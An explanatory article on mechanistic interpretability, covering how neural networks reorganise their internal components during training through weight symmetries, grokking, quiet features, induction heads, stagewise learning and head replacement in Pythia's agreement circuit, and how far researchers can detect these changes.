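# How AI systems reorganise their internal components, and whether people can see it

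## What it means for a network to reorganise itself

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. Current AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on neural networks. Engineers choose a network's general shape, supply examples, and let an automatic procedure called training adjust the numbers until the outputs are good, rather than writing its behaviour by hand. The division of labour inside the network keeps changing during this training and any later rounds. A network reorganises itself when it starts using different internal parts for a job, or the same parts in a different way, whether or not its outputs change.

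In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. They warn that when a model keeps training after release, the mechanism behind a behaviour may change while measured performance stays the same. This matters for safety because most safety testing looks at outputs and could miss such a change.

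### The parts

A network's weights are its adjustable numbers. In a network that estimates house prices, one weight might set how much each extra square metre adds to the estimate. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally while it processes one input, so they differ from house to house while the weights stay the same.

Training reduces a single number, the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are on average. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and its loss is high when it gives a low probability to the piece that follows. The usual training method, gradient descent, calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, moves all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Comparing the checkpoints from steps 10,000 and 20,000 is the most direct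 way to find out what training changed between them. Much of the research relies on model families, such as Pythia, whose makers publish their checkpoints.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into words or fragments of words and keeps a list of numbers for each position. A stack of layers then updates those lists. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one position to another. In "Mary lost her keys", for example, a head might carry information about "Mary" to the position of "her". Each layer also contains a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the information at each position separately and often supplies stored facts. Every component adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. Because the results are added together, the contribution of a single head is fairly easy to isolate. One component can also take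 over another's work, because later layers receive only the total.

A feature is a pattern of activation that stands for a concept, such as "plural noun". Single neurons (the individual units of a layer) often make poor features because one neuron may respond strongly to several unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns spread over many neurons. Barez and colleagues say that a feature's activation should predict the presence of the concept, and that changing the feature should change the related behaviour. Researchers often find candidate features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. For a sentence about Paris, a few entries such as "French city" and "capital" might become active while the rest stayed at zero. Some features found this way play no causal role in the original network, so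 researchers need to test separately whether changing a feature changes the behaviour.

A circuit is the small set of connected components that carries out a given task. In one well-studied circuit, two attention heads work together to continue a repeated sequence. Given A B C A B, they find what followed the earlier B and raise the probability of C. The standard test of a proposed circuit is ablation, which means switching off or replacing a component to see whether the output depends on it. If the model stops predicting C when a researcher switches off one of the heads, that head contributed to the prediction. If the model still predicts C, the head may have contributed anyway, because other components sometimes compensate for a missing one, which researchers call the hydra effect.

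### What "self" means

When a network reorganises itself, the learning process rearranges its parts and nobody designs the new arrangement. The word "reorganise" implies no intention, just as chemists imply none when they say that molecules self-assemble. As Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The rule that updates the weights contains no reference to features or circuits, which are descriptions people apply afterwards.

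In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Morcos, Schwab and Frankle (2020) found that a network's weights already depend strongly on one another after a few hundred training steps. They could approximate the early changes of ordinary training by first training on blurred inputs, or on an auxiliary task that needs no human labels, although labels sped up the process considerably. So at least some of this structure comes from regularities in the data and depends little on the task the engineers set.

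People influence how a network reorganises itself by choosing the data, architecture and training settings. One technique, gradient routing, restricts which weights training can change for a chosen concept, so that the computation for that concept forms in a designated region of the network. Training still determines what that computation is.

### Many weight settings, one function

The smallest useful example has one hidden unit and two weights:

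f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁ · x)

The unit multiplies the input by w₁, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies the result by w₂. The zeroing step is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and is standard in neural networks. If w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, an input of 1 produces a hidden activation of 2 and an output of 6. With w₁ = 6 and w₂ = 1, the same input produces a hidden activation of 6, but the output is still 6. Both versions, like any pair of positive weights whose product is 6, return 6x for every positive x and zero for every negative x.

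Every ReLU unit in a network of any size has the same freedom. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias (a constant that the unit adds before the zeroing step) by a positive number α, and dividing its outgoing weights by α, leaves the function unchanged because max(0, αz) equals α · max(0, z).

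Outputs give training no reason to favour one version over another. A common addition to the loss does. Weight decay is a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and engineers use it to keep weights small. That sum is 2² + 3² = 13 for the first version and 6² + 1² = 37 for the second. The best available value follows from a line of algebra:

w₁² + w₂² = (w₁ − w₂)² + 2w₁w₂

With the product fixed at 6, the last term is always 12, so the total is smallest when the two weights are equal. This happens at w₁ = w₂ = √6 (about 2.45), where the total is 12. A network that starts at (6, 1) drifts along the curve of equivalent settings, passes (3, 2), where the total is 13, and stops near (2.45, 2.45). A network that starts at (2, 3) reaches the same point from the other side. In both cases the outputs stay the same, so someone watching only the outputs would not detect the change.

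"Nothing" is a slight idealisation, because the penalty also shrinks the product. If the error is (w₁w₂ − 6)² and the penalty is λ times the sum of squares, the best slope is 6 − λ, so a λ of 0.01 gives 5.99. The discrepancy disappears as the penalty weakens. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) proves a similar, more general result that as the penalty goes to zero, the solutions approach the smallest weights that still give a best fit.

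The balance between incoming and outgoing weights also holds beyond the toy example. *PathProx* (2022) proves that at the minimum of a loss with weight decay, the incoming and outgoing weights of every ReLU unit have equal norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). The proof uses the same argument as the toy example, that rescaling an unbalanced unit would lower the penalty without changing the function. Real training rarely reaches the exact minimum, but *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) shows that a weaker balance, between whole adjacent layers, holds at any local minimum.

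Whether the drift happens depends on the training settings, so the same network trained on the same data could undergo a silent internal rearrangement under some settings and not others. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) explains that under plain gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no penalty, the difference between a unit's squared incoming and squared outgoing weights never changes. For (6, 1), that difference would stay at 35 however long training ran. Weight decay shrinks the difference exponentially, and large training steps also reduce it, according to experiments that the review cites.

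A second symmetry is swapping hidden units. If two units in a layer are exchanged, each with its incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function, because the output is a sum over units and the order of a sum does not matter. Ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways without changing the function. In transformers, the heads within a layer can also be swapped, and the two weight matrices that determine where each head attends can change together in infinitely many ways that cancel out.

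Swaps mostly cause trouble when researchers compare separately trained networks. Within a single run, the weights move in small steps, and usually no path between two orderings keeps the network's function constant along the way. Extra units can create such a path. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof of this for networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, in place of ReLU. If such a network starts with no redundant units, adding one unit per layer is enough to join all the reordered copies into a single connected set.

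### Relabelling and change of mechanism

Rescaling and swapping are forms of relabelling, which changes a network's numbers but not its computation. An observer who compared the toy network's weights before and after the drift would find that w₁ had fallen by 59 per cent, and that the unit's activation had fallen by the same proportion on every positive input. Both findings would be correct, but the unit's role in the computation would be the same. A method for tracking reorganisation has to discount such changes or it will constantly raise false alarms.

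Relabelling doesn't change a network's current outputs, so it can't be detected from them, but it can change how the network responds to further training. *Path-SGD* (2015) shows that two networks which differ only by rescaling can compute very different functions after one more training step. The same happens in the toy network. Suppose the correct answer for x = 1 changes from 6 to 7, and both versions take one gradient step of size 0.1 on half the squared error. The weights (2, 3) become (2.3, 3.2), and the output is 7.36. The weights (6, 1) become (6.1, 1.6), and the output is 9.76.

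A change of mechanism is a change that no rescaling or swapping can undo. Compare the toy network with one that has a second hidden unit:

g(x) = 6 · max(0, x) − 6 · max(0, −x)

For positive inputs, g and the original network both return 6x. For x = −1, the original returns 0 and g returns −6. If the training data contain only positive numbers, the two networks have the same loss and the same test scores on similar data.

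Zhao and colleagues formally distinguish changes to the weights that preserve the output on every possible input from changes that preserve only the output on certain data, or only the average loss over a distribution. For tanh networks, mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, two networks that agree on all inputs must have the same weights, apart from swapped units and flipped signs. A real difference in mechanism between two such networks must therefore change the output on some input. ReLU networks allow more variation. For example, a unit that always outputs zero can have many unrelated weight settings. Large models may also contain redundant routes to the same result. Even so, when an internal change appears to leave the output unchanged, this is often only because nobody has tried the inputs on which the output would differ. Grokking, in which a network suddenly succeeds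 on unseen examples long after it has memorised the training examples, involves two mechanisms that both fit the training data but differ on other inputs.

One proposed criterion, which Barez and colleagues take from earlier work by Lubana and co-workers, counts two networks as mechanistically similar when the same transformations of the input leave both unaffected. The functions f and g fail this test because moving the input from −1 to −2 leaves f at 0 but takes g from −6 to −12. The criterion can miss a reorganisation in which the algorithm stays the same but moves to different components. For instance, a head in one layer may take over a job from a head in another. Swapping units within a layer cannot produce that change, and the network may still respond to every transformation of its input as before. A safety monitor attached to the original head could then fail.

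### Four degrees of legibility

A reorganisation is legible to the extent that a human observer can understand it. Understanding has four degrees: knowing that a change happened, where it happened, what it was, and how it affects behaviour. The two toy cases differ in which of these an observer can know.

| Degree | Drift from (6, 1) to (2.45, 2.45) | Change from f to g |
|---|---|---|
| That | Visible in the weights and in the activations | Visible in the weights; a recording of the second unit on positive inputs shows only zeros |
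| Where | The single hidden unit | The second hidden unit |
| What | A rescaling | A new rule for negative inputs |
| What follows | Same outputs now, a different response to further training | Different outputs on negative inputs |

Barez and colleagues lay out a similar sequence for studying abrupt changes during training: detect the transition, measure the internals beneath it, attribute it to components, and explain it. In practice, a method can achieve some of these steps without the others. Some measurements, such as the local learning coefficient (an estimate of how many nearby weight settings do almost as well), can detect that the network has changed without locating the change. Ablation is good at locating a change but much weaker at explaining what changed, since a component with a strong effect may still be a small part of the mechanism. Explaining what changed is also difficult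 because some of a network's concepts may have no natural description in human terms.

"What follows" includes the resources a network uses as well as its behaviour. The obvious measure of these resources, the sum of squared weights, is misleading here. It fell from 37 to 12 in the drift from (6, 1), but the network still uses one hidden unit and performs the same two multiplications for every input, so it has freed no capacity.

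## How new mechanisms form before the outputs show them

The best-understood case of hidden reorganisation is a small transformer learning arithmetic. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained such networks to complete tables of results, such as every x divided by y modulo 97. (Modular arithmetic wraps around like a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 modulo 12.) They gave each number its own arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input revealed that 5 comes after 4. They trained the network on half of the table and tested it on the other half. Within 1,000 steps it answered the training questions almost perfectly. On the test half it showed very little sign of success until step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly everything right. This was the first report of such a delay, which is known as grokking.

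For roughly 99,000 steps, neither score gave much reason to keep training. The scores also couldn't show whether the network was changing internally during that time or reached the answer by chance late in training. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) settled the question for a closely related task, addition modulo 113, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They worked out what the finished network computes, then looked for the same computation earlier in training.

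### The finished algorithm

Nanda and colleagues used a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 hidden units. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and they trained on 30 per cent of them for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The network turned out to add by rotation. It represents a number a as a turn of 2πka/113 around a circle, for a few whole-number values of k called key frequencies. It then gives each candidate answer c a score, or logit, of roughly

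score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The computation has three steps. The embedding, a list of numbers the network looks up for each input symbol, supplies the sine and cosine of the angles for a and b. The attention heads and the multilayer perceptron multiply these to get the sine and cosine for a + b, using identities such as cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. The output weights then compare the combined angle with the angle for every c by taking the cosine of the difference. This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the difference is a whole number of turns, and because 113 is prime, that happens only for the correct c.

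One frequency would therefore be enough to pick out the right answer, but only by a hair. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Take 50 + 70, which is 120, or 7 modulo 113. With equal weight on each frequency, four of the candidate answers score as follows:

| Candidate c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
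| 112 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 104 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |

At k = 14 alone, 112 scores 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer, but the other frequencies lower its total. Being numerically close to the correct answer doesn't help here, since 6 is close and has the lowest total of the four.

The evidence for this account is unusually strong. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss sharply. Deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest had been mostly noise. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, also added by rotation, but with different sets of three or four frequencies.

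### Tracking the circuit through the plateau

Because they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could build two progress measures, which change steadily while the ordinary metrics stay flat. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in a checkpoint's output scores. A low value means the rotation circuit already works. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the key frequencies are deleted. Memorised answers spread over all frequencies and survive this deletion fairly well, so a high value means the network has come to depend on rotation even for examples it had memorised.

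Training then falls into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the middle phase the training loss is flat too. For 8,000 epochs the network keeps giving the same correct answers to the training questions while gradually changing how it produces them. This is reorganisation in the strict sense, and neither of the ordinary curves shows it.

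The test loss stays flat because the memorising parts are still active. On unseen sums, they add confident but wrong predictions to the output, which mask the growing circuit's contribution. If a researcher removes those predictions by hand, the network can already generalise before the cleanup phase. In that phase, weight decay removes the memorising parts and test accuracy suddenly improves. An observer who dated the new mechanism's formation by that jump would be thousands of epochs late.

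### Why the memorised answers lose out

In the two-weight toy network, weight decay only rescaled the weights. During grokking, it appears to shift the network's computation from one mechanism to another. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, developed this idea into a theory with testable predictions.

A network with perfect training accuracy can still lower its loss by making the correct answer's logit larger, because the usual classification loss never quite reaches zero. Larger logits normally require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces a given logit with a small weight norm. When a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit both fit the training data, training can keep lowering the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other. In their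 account, grokking follows if the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn.

To check that these ingredients are enough, they built a simulation from two fixed lookup tables. One gave correct answers on every example, while the other was correct on the training examples but confidently wrong on the test examples. Gradient descent could adjust only how strongly each table contributed. When the correct table needed smaller weights and its contribution grew more slowly at first, the test loss fell late, as in grokking. When the correct table needed larger weights instead, the test loss never fell. When both tables' contributions grew at the same speed, the test loss fell along with the training loss.

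Under the theory, a memorising circuit needs larger weights as the training set grows, because it has to store every example. A rotation circuit needs weights of the same size for 2,000 sums as for 10,000. Below some critical dataset size, memorising should therefore need smaller weights than rotation, and training should favour it. Varma and colleagues derived four predictions from the theory and tested them on addition modulo 113.

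They first measured how large a network's weights had to be to produce a given logit, or output score. To get pure memorisers, they trained networks on random labels, which have no pattern to learn. To get pure generalisers, they trained networks on large datasets and checked that the rotation algorithm produced over 95 per cent of the size of the logits. For the same logit, memorisers needed larger weights as the dataset grew, but generalisers did not. Individual runs varied a great deal, though, and some memorisers needed smaller weights than some generalisers.

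Two further predictions concern what they named ungrokking. They continued training a network that had reached 100 per cent test accuracy, using only a small subset of the same data. If the subset was smaller than the critical size, test accuracy fell to near zero. The transition was sharp, and as predicted it came at the same dataset size whatever the strength of the weight decay. The subset contained no mislabelled examples, and the network already answered all of it correctly, so training accuracy would not have shown that memorised cases were replacing a general method.

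The fourth prediction, semi-grokking, has less support. Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might settle on a mixture of them. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks, each on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums. At least six ended with clearly middling test accuracy long after they had learned the training set, including one that reached 83 per cent. The theory allows this outcome but doesn't strictly require it, since the networks could also have settled on one circuit, so these runs add only a little evidence for the theory.

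The harder problem for the theory is that grokking also happens without weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in their most dramatic run, on the division table. But Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without some form of regularisation, meaning a constraint that discourages complicated solutions. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, worked in place of weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not. Varma and colleagues concede that their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent tends slightly towards solutions with small weights, which would explain why removing weight decay slows grokking but doesn't prevent it. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. They also leave open why the delay grows so steeply with less data. In one of Power and colleagues' tasks, removing one percentage point of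 the data raised the median time to success by 40 to 50 per cent.

### Quiet features

Grokking is a special case because the network already fits its training data perfectly when the new circuit forms. New structure can also form while a network still fails at its task, even on the training data. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained transformers on ten standard computer science problems, including binary addition, multiplication and several graph searches. Each network saw its training data at most once, so memorisation played little part. In six of the tasks, the loss stayed level or fell slowly over a wide range of training budgets, then dropped steeply.

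Naidu and colleagues examined the slow phase by looking for the intermediate results that a textbook algorithm would need. In binary addition, one of these is the carry, the 1 that moves to the next column when a column overflows. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a particular value from a network's activations. As a control, they fitted the same kind of probe to a network with random weights. In the trained networks, probes could read carries from the early columns before the loss fell. They could also read intermediate results early in multiplication, breadth-first search and finding the run of numbers with the largest sum. Naidu and colleagues call these quiet features. The pattern appeared both across networks trained with progressively larger budgets and across checkpoints of a single run.

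A network can compute a correct intermediate result without lowering its loss. In binary addition, each output bit depends on the two input bits in its column and the carry. Suppose a network has worked out the carry and one input bit but cannot yet locate the other. The missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and changing it flips the output bit, so the network still can't predict the output better than chance, and its loss on that bit hasn't moved. Naidu and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that these tasks are close to all-or-nothing.

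A probe can detect information that a network never uses, so the researchers also ran ablations. They shifted the activations along the probe's direction just far enough that the probe could no longer distinguish 0 from 1, then compared the damage with the damage from removing a random direction.

| Task and feature | Loss, intact | Feature removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition, carry | 0.00000000075 | 0.031 | 0.00000000078 |
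| 16-bit addition, next input bit | 0.00000000075 | 0.00000000075 | 0.00000000085 |
| 32-bit addition, next input bit | 0.00000000015 | 0.79 | 0.000035 |
| Breadth-first search, queue of points to visit | 0.0011 | 0.13 | 0.0046 |
| Largest-sum run, sign of the previous number | 0.0046 | 0.014 | 0.0063 |

Most of the features clearly matter, but the next input bit in 16-bit addition does not, even though a probe can read it and the same feature is vital at 32 bits. A successful probe therefore shows that information is present, but not whether the network depends on it.

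The ablations also provide only limited evidence about the plateau. The intact networks had practically zero loss on addition, so they had already solved the task. The results show that a finished network uses the carry, but not whether the carry contributed during the slow phase. By the coin-toss argument, it may have contributed almost nothing then. Many quiet features also became harder to read again after the loss dropped. The networks may have switched to a different representation at that point, but Naidu and colleagues did not pursue this.

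### Induction heads in language models

The best-documented case in language models is a two-head circuit that continues repeated sequences. One head copies information about each token (a word or fragment of a word) to the position after it. A second head, in a later layer, uses that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) call this second head an induction head in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They test for it on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of language can't help. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and raise that token's score.

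Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared during a short period early in training, and the model's ability to learn from context rose abruptly in the same period. They measured this ability by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th, since a model that uses context well should predict later tokens much better.

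This change did leave a trace in the outputs, a small bump in the training loss. The bump provides only the first of the four degrees of legibility, which is that an observer can tell something happened. Its shape doesn't show that attention heads or copying were involved. Olsson and colleagues found that out by examining the heads directly.

Many things change early in training, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the heads caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues altered the transformer's architecture in ways that changed whether and when induction heads could form, and the improvement in context use shifted accordingly. When they switched off the induction heads in small trained models, most of the ability to use context disappeared. They rate their evidence as strong and causal for small models built only from attention heads. For large models they describe it as correlational,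 and they treat the claim that induction heads account for most learning from context as a hypothesis. The circuit may not last. Varma and colleagues cite work in which answers stored in the weights later replaced it in models trained without weight decay.

### Why learning comes in stages

It is puzzling that training finds the induction circuit, because gradient descent strengthens only what already helps. The puzzle is clearest in an experiment by Nanda and colleagues, in which small transformers formed the circuit while training on random tokens with one repeated stretch. In such data the previous token doesn't help predict the next one, so a head that copies the previous token can't lower the loss by itself. The induction head can't work until that copying head exists.

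Their favoured explanation, which they label speculative, is that faint versions of both parts exist from the start. A head that attends equally to all earlier tokens passes on a little information about the previous one by accident. That makes a crude induction head very slightly useful, which makes better copying slightly more useful. As each part improves, improving the other becomes more useful, so progress speeds up.

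The two-weight toy network shows the same acceleration. Suppose the correct output for x = 1 is 1, both weights start at 0.01, and training takes gradient steps of size 0.1 on half the squared error. Each weight's update is proportional to the other weight, so both weights change very little at first. After 24 steps each weight has grown almost tenfold, to 0.098, but the loss has fallen by only 2 per cent. After 24 more steps the weights are at 0.71 and the loss is 76 per cent below its starting value. The weights grew at a fairly steady percentage rate for most of these steps. The loss curve looks like a plateau followed by a drop because the output depends on the product of the two weights, which is very small while both weights are small.

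A network with several things to learn can go through several plateaus in a row. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes this process in terms of saddles, which are weight settings where the loss is almost level in most directions but slopes down in a few. In its experiments, transformers had to learn three attention patterns of unequal importance. Training carried the weights close to one saddle after another, and the patterns appeared one at a time. When the patterns were equally important, the network learned one first and then the other two together. Smaller starting weights slowed the whole sequence, as in the toy example. In the extreme case, the heads started out exactly alike, received identical updates and could never specialise, so the network learned only the first pattern.

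Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, explains the order of the stages and the height of each plateau for a transformer trained on an artificial language. Each sentence grows from a single root symbol through three layers of rules, and each rule replaces one symbol with two or three others. The transformer has to predict the last token from all the earlier ones, with no information about the hidden symbols or the rules. The grammar is random enough that its statistics can be calculated, so Parley could work out in advance how well a predictor would do if it used only the neighbouring tokens, or only the lower levels of hidden structure.

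The transformers' loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the calculated values. Tokens near the final token have the strongest statistical link to it, so the network learns to use those first. The deeper symbols connect wider stretches of the sentence through weaker correlations, and the network learns them later. Probes confirmed that the corresponding hidden symbols appeared in the activations at each drop in loss. Early in training, only the first few layers did much. By the end, the middle layers held the most abstract information about the sentence and the later layers turned it into a prediction.

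In this setting, researchers can tell which mechanism has formed from the loss curve alone, because they know what each plateau means. This requires knowing the complete grammar, which nobody does for ordinary text. Parley also does not establish how much data each stage takes, so its account covers the order of the stages better than their timing.

### From small tasks to large models

Grokking in its original form is probably little direct evidence of how large language models train, because the delay depends on scarce data. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60 per cent or more of the possible sums, the network generalised at once. When they gave a transformer freshly generated five-digit additions at every step, training and test loss fell together, but with only 700 fixed examples the delay returned. Training on huge text collections, in which most passages appear once or a few times,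 is more like training on fresh examples. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, also produced the delay in networks that handled images, language and molecules, and removed it from algorithmic tasks. Varma and colleagues attribute the delay on ordinary data mainly to starting from very large weights, which engineers would normally avoid.

Mechanisms can still form suddenly when training data is plentiful. In the five-digit additions, the network learned each of the six output digits in its own abrupt step. Most of these steps appeared as small bumps in the average loss, but one was not visible because it overlapped with the end of another. A language model's average loss covers far more skills, so a smooth curve is weak evidence that nothing abrupt is happening inside the model. Naidu and colleagues also raise this point about the smooth trends that researchers usually report for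 large models.

The other limit is that every measure here requires knowing what to look for. Restricted loss requires the key frequencies, which differ between runs and which Nanda and colleagues could read only from the finished network. They mention that computing excluded loss for all 56 distinct frequencies and taking the largest value would get around the differences between runs, but even that assumes a solution made of waves. Naidu and colleagues' probes don't require a finished network, but they do require a guess about the algorithm, and a transformer that added by some unfamiliar method could make plenty of progress without ever representing a carry. The test for induction heads takes little compute and works on any checkpoint of any language model, but its designers had already analysed the circuit in two-layer models.

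These measures also give little warning. Restricted loss fell for thousands of epochs before test loss did, but Nanda and colleagues had no threshold for predicting when test loss would suddenly drop, even for a one-layer network whose algorithm they understood almost completely.

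## How a working mechanism is replaced while the task is still done

Language models continue training long after they can do a task. The Pythia models acquire most of their grammar within about 10,000 steps but are trained for 143,000. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) compared checkpoints from before and after that point. Performance on the paper's grammatical task changed little, but in the largest model studied, a different attention head took over the main role, and far fewer neurons accounted for most of the effect.

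### Subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B

The task was subject–verb agreement across a distracting phrase. "The guard near the doctors" should continue with "is", and "The guards near the doctors" with "are". A model has to recognise whether the subject is singular or plural, retain that information past the nearer noun and choose the matching verb. Yao and colleagues tested 192 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and counted a pair as correct only if the model preferred the right verb in both. At steps 256 and 512 the models always preferred singular verbs, so they got half of the sentences right but almost none of the pairs.

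By step 2,000, Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights, got 190 of the pairs right (99.0 per cent). At the end of training it got 182 right (94.8 per cent). The late errors came from sentences in which the subject was singular and the distracting noun plural, or the reverse. Yao and colleagues find the decline puzzling, and they did not test whether the internal changes caused it.

To locate the responsible parts, they used the agreement gap G, the average logarithm of how many times more probable the right verb is than the wrong one. The final model's gap was 3.48, which corresponds to the right verb being about 32 times as probable. They then intervened on a component in two ways:

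necessity = (G − G_ablated) / G

sufficiency = (G − G_swapped) / (G − G_partner)

G_ablated is the gap after replacing the component's activations with an average over many sentences. G_swapped is the gap after replacing them with the activations from the partner sentence, whose subject has the opposite grammatical number. G_partner is the gap when the model reads the partner sentence itself. Here it is −3.48, which is negative because the preference reverses.

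L13 H7 is head 7 in layer 13, counting from zero. Ablating it in the final model left a gap of 1.15, so its necessity was (3.48 − 1.15) / 3.48, or 67 per cent. Swapping only this head's activations gave a gap of −1.25, which means the model preferred the wrong verb on average. The head's sufficiency was therefore 4.73 / 6.96, or 68 per cent.

Pythia-1B also has 131,072 neurons in its multilayer perceptrons, which Yao and colleagues ranked with a quicker estimate called relevance patching (RelP). It multiplies a neuron's activation by a gradient, the rate at which the gap would rise if the activation rose slightly. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.1 would score 0.2. Ordinary gradients can mislead because the rate for a tiny change may not hold for a large one. RelP reduces this problem by freezing every nonlinear step at the value it took for the current sentence, so that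 the rest of the network acts as a weighted sum.

RelP scores only identify candidates, so the researchers intervened on the top-ranked neurons together and estimated how many were needed to reach 50 per cent on both measures. The table gives that number for neurons at the subject's position. For each head, it gives the lower of the scores on the two measures, in per cent.

| Training step | Subject neurons | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 |
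|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49 | 31 | under 4 |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51 | 24 | 12 |
| 8,000 | 42 | 43 | 18 | 22 |
| 18,000 | 21 | 25 | 15 | 41 |
| 50,000 | 41 | 9 | 14 | 55 |
| 143,000 | 31 | 4 | 14 | 67 |

Most of the shrinkage happened by step 18,000. The later rise to 41 may mean little, because Yao and colleagues tested only powers of two and interpolated between them. All 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 were already among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the final set. The count measures how concentrated the effect is, but it doesn't show that the hundreds of other neurons stopped contributing or became free for other work.

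### How the neurons changed heads

To test whether the neurons and the heads had changed independently, Yao and colleagues traced which head each neuron's influence passed through. They replaced a neuron's activation with its activation from the partner sentence and measured the effect on the predicted verb. They then repeated the swap while holding one head's input from that position at its original value. Any part of the effect that disappeared must have travelled through that head. For example, if a swap moved the prediction by 5 per cent normally and by 1 per cent with L15 H7 held fixed, four-fifths of the neuron's influence would have passed through L15 H7. For neurons that act after the head, they swapped the head's output and held the neuron at its original value instead.

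They did this for the 32 top-ranked neurons at each of three positions: the subject, the preposition and the point where the model predicts the verb. Early in training, the influence ran mainly through L15 H7. At intermediate checkpoints, many of the earlier neurons fed both L15 H7 and L13 H7. By the end, most of the neurons worked with L13 H7. Many of the neurons that register the subject's number therefore stayed in use, but their output went to a different head.

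The new route also differs from the old one in what happens before and after the head. L15 is the last layer, so little processing can follow L15 H7. L13 is followed by two more layers, and the final model uses neurons in both to adjust the verb. In the final model, L13 H7 also takes information from the preposition's position, with about half the effect of what it takes from the subject's. Only attention moves information between positions, so some earlier head must have carried the subject's number to the preposition. L15 H7 made almost no use of this indirect path.

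Yao and colleagues then searched the final model for a small circuit that accounted for most of the new route, and found one made up of L13 H7 and 18 neurons. Ten of the neurons respond strongly to plural subjects, three promote the correct verb and five suppress it. The circuit had a necessity of 78 per cent and a sufficiency of 83 per cent, close to the 83 and 88 per cent for L13 H7 with all the neurons in the relevant layers and positions. They selected and pruned the neurons partly by hand, and don't claim that the circuit is complete.

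The small circuit worked nearly as well on natural sentences from Wikipedia, but its sufficiency fell sharply to 42 per cent when an adverb such as "often" came just before the verb. So even at a single checkpoint, one behaviour can rely on different parts of the model in slightly different sentences.

Yao and colleagues repeated the main measurements on ten runs of the smaller Pythia-410M, each trained from a different random seed. In the eight ordinary runs, the number of subject neurons fell from 345–766 at step 2,000 to 6–58 at the end. No run kept the same three leading heads. The top head changed in six of the ten runs, and its replacement was in an earlier layer in three, a later layer in two and the same layer in one. An advantage from finishing earlier in the network might explain the change in Pythia-1B, but it can't explain the replacements in later layers or the same layer.

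The other two runs had loss spikes (sudden rises in training loss). One of them had 12 subject neurons at step 50,000 and 30 at the end, with none in common. Its spike, around step 83,000, did not worsen its verb agreement, so tests of this task alone would not have shown that all its main subject neurons had been replaced. The other run lost much of its ability to make verbs agree, relearned it, and ended with 255 neurons, probably because training stopped before the number could fall again.

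Yao and colleagues suggest that the network first assembles a loose circuit from whatever features help, which then serves as a scaffold for a more specialised one. The checkpoints fit that account, but none of the experiments tests it. The researchers also give no general explanation of why the leading heads change.

### Stable algorithms and changing components

An algorithm here is a series of steps, such as detecting whether the subject is singular or plural, moving that information to the verb's position, and choosing a matching verb. The components are the neurons and attention heads that perform those steps. Either can change without the other; for example, different neurons and heads can come to perform the same steps.

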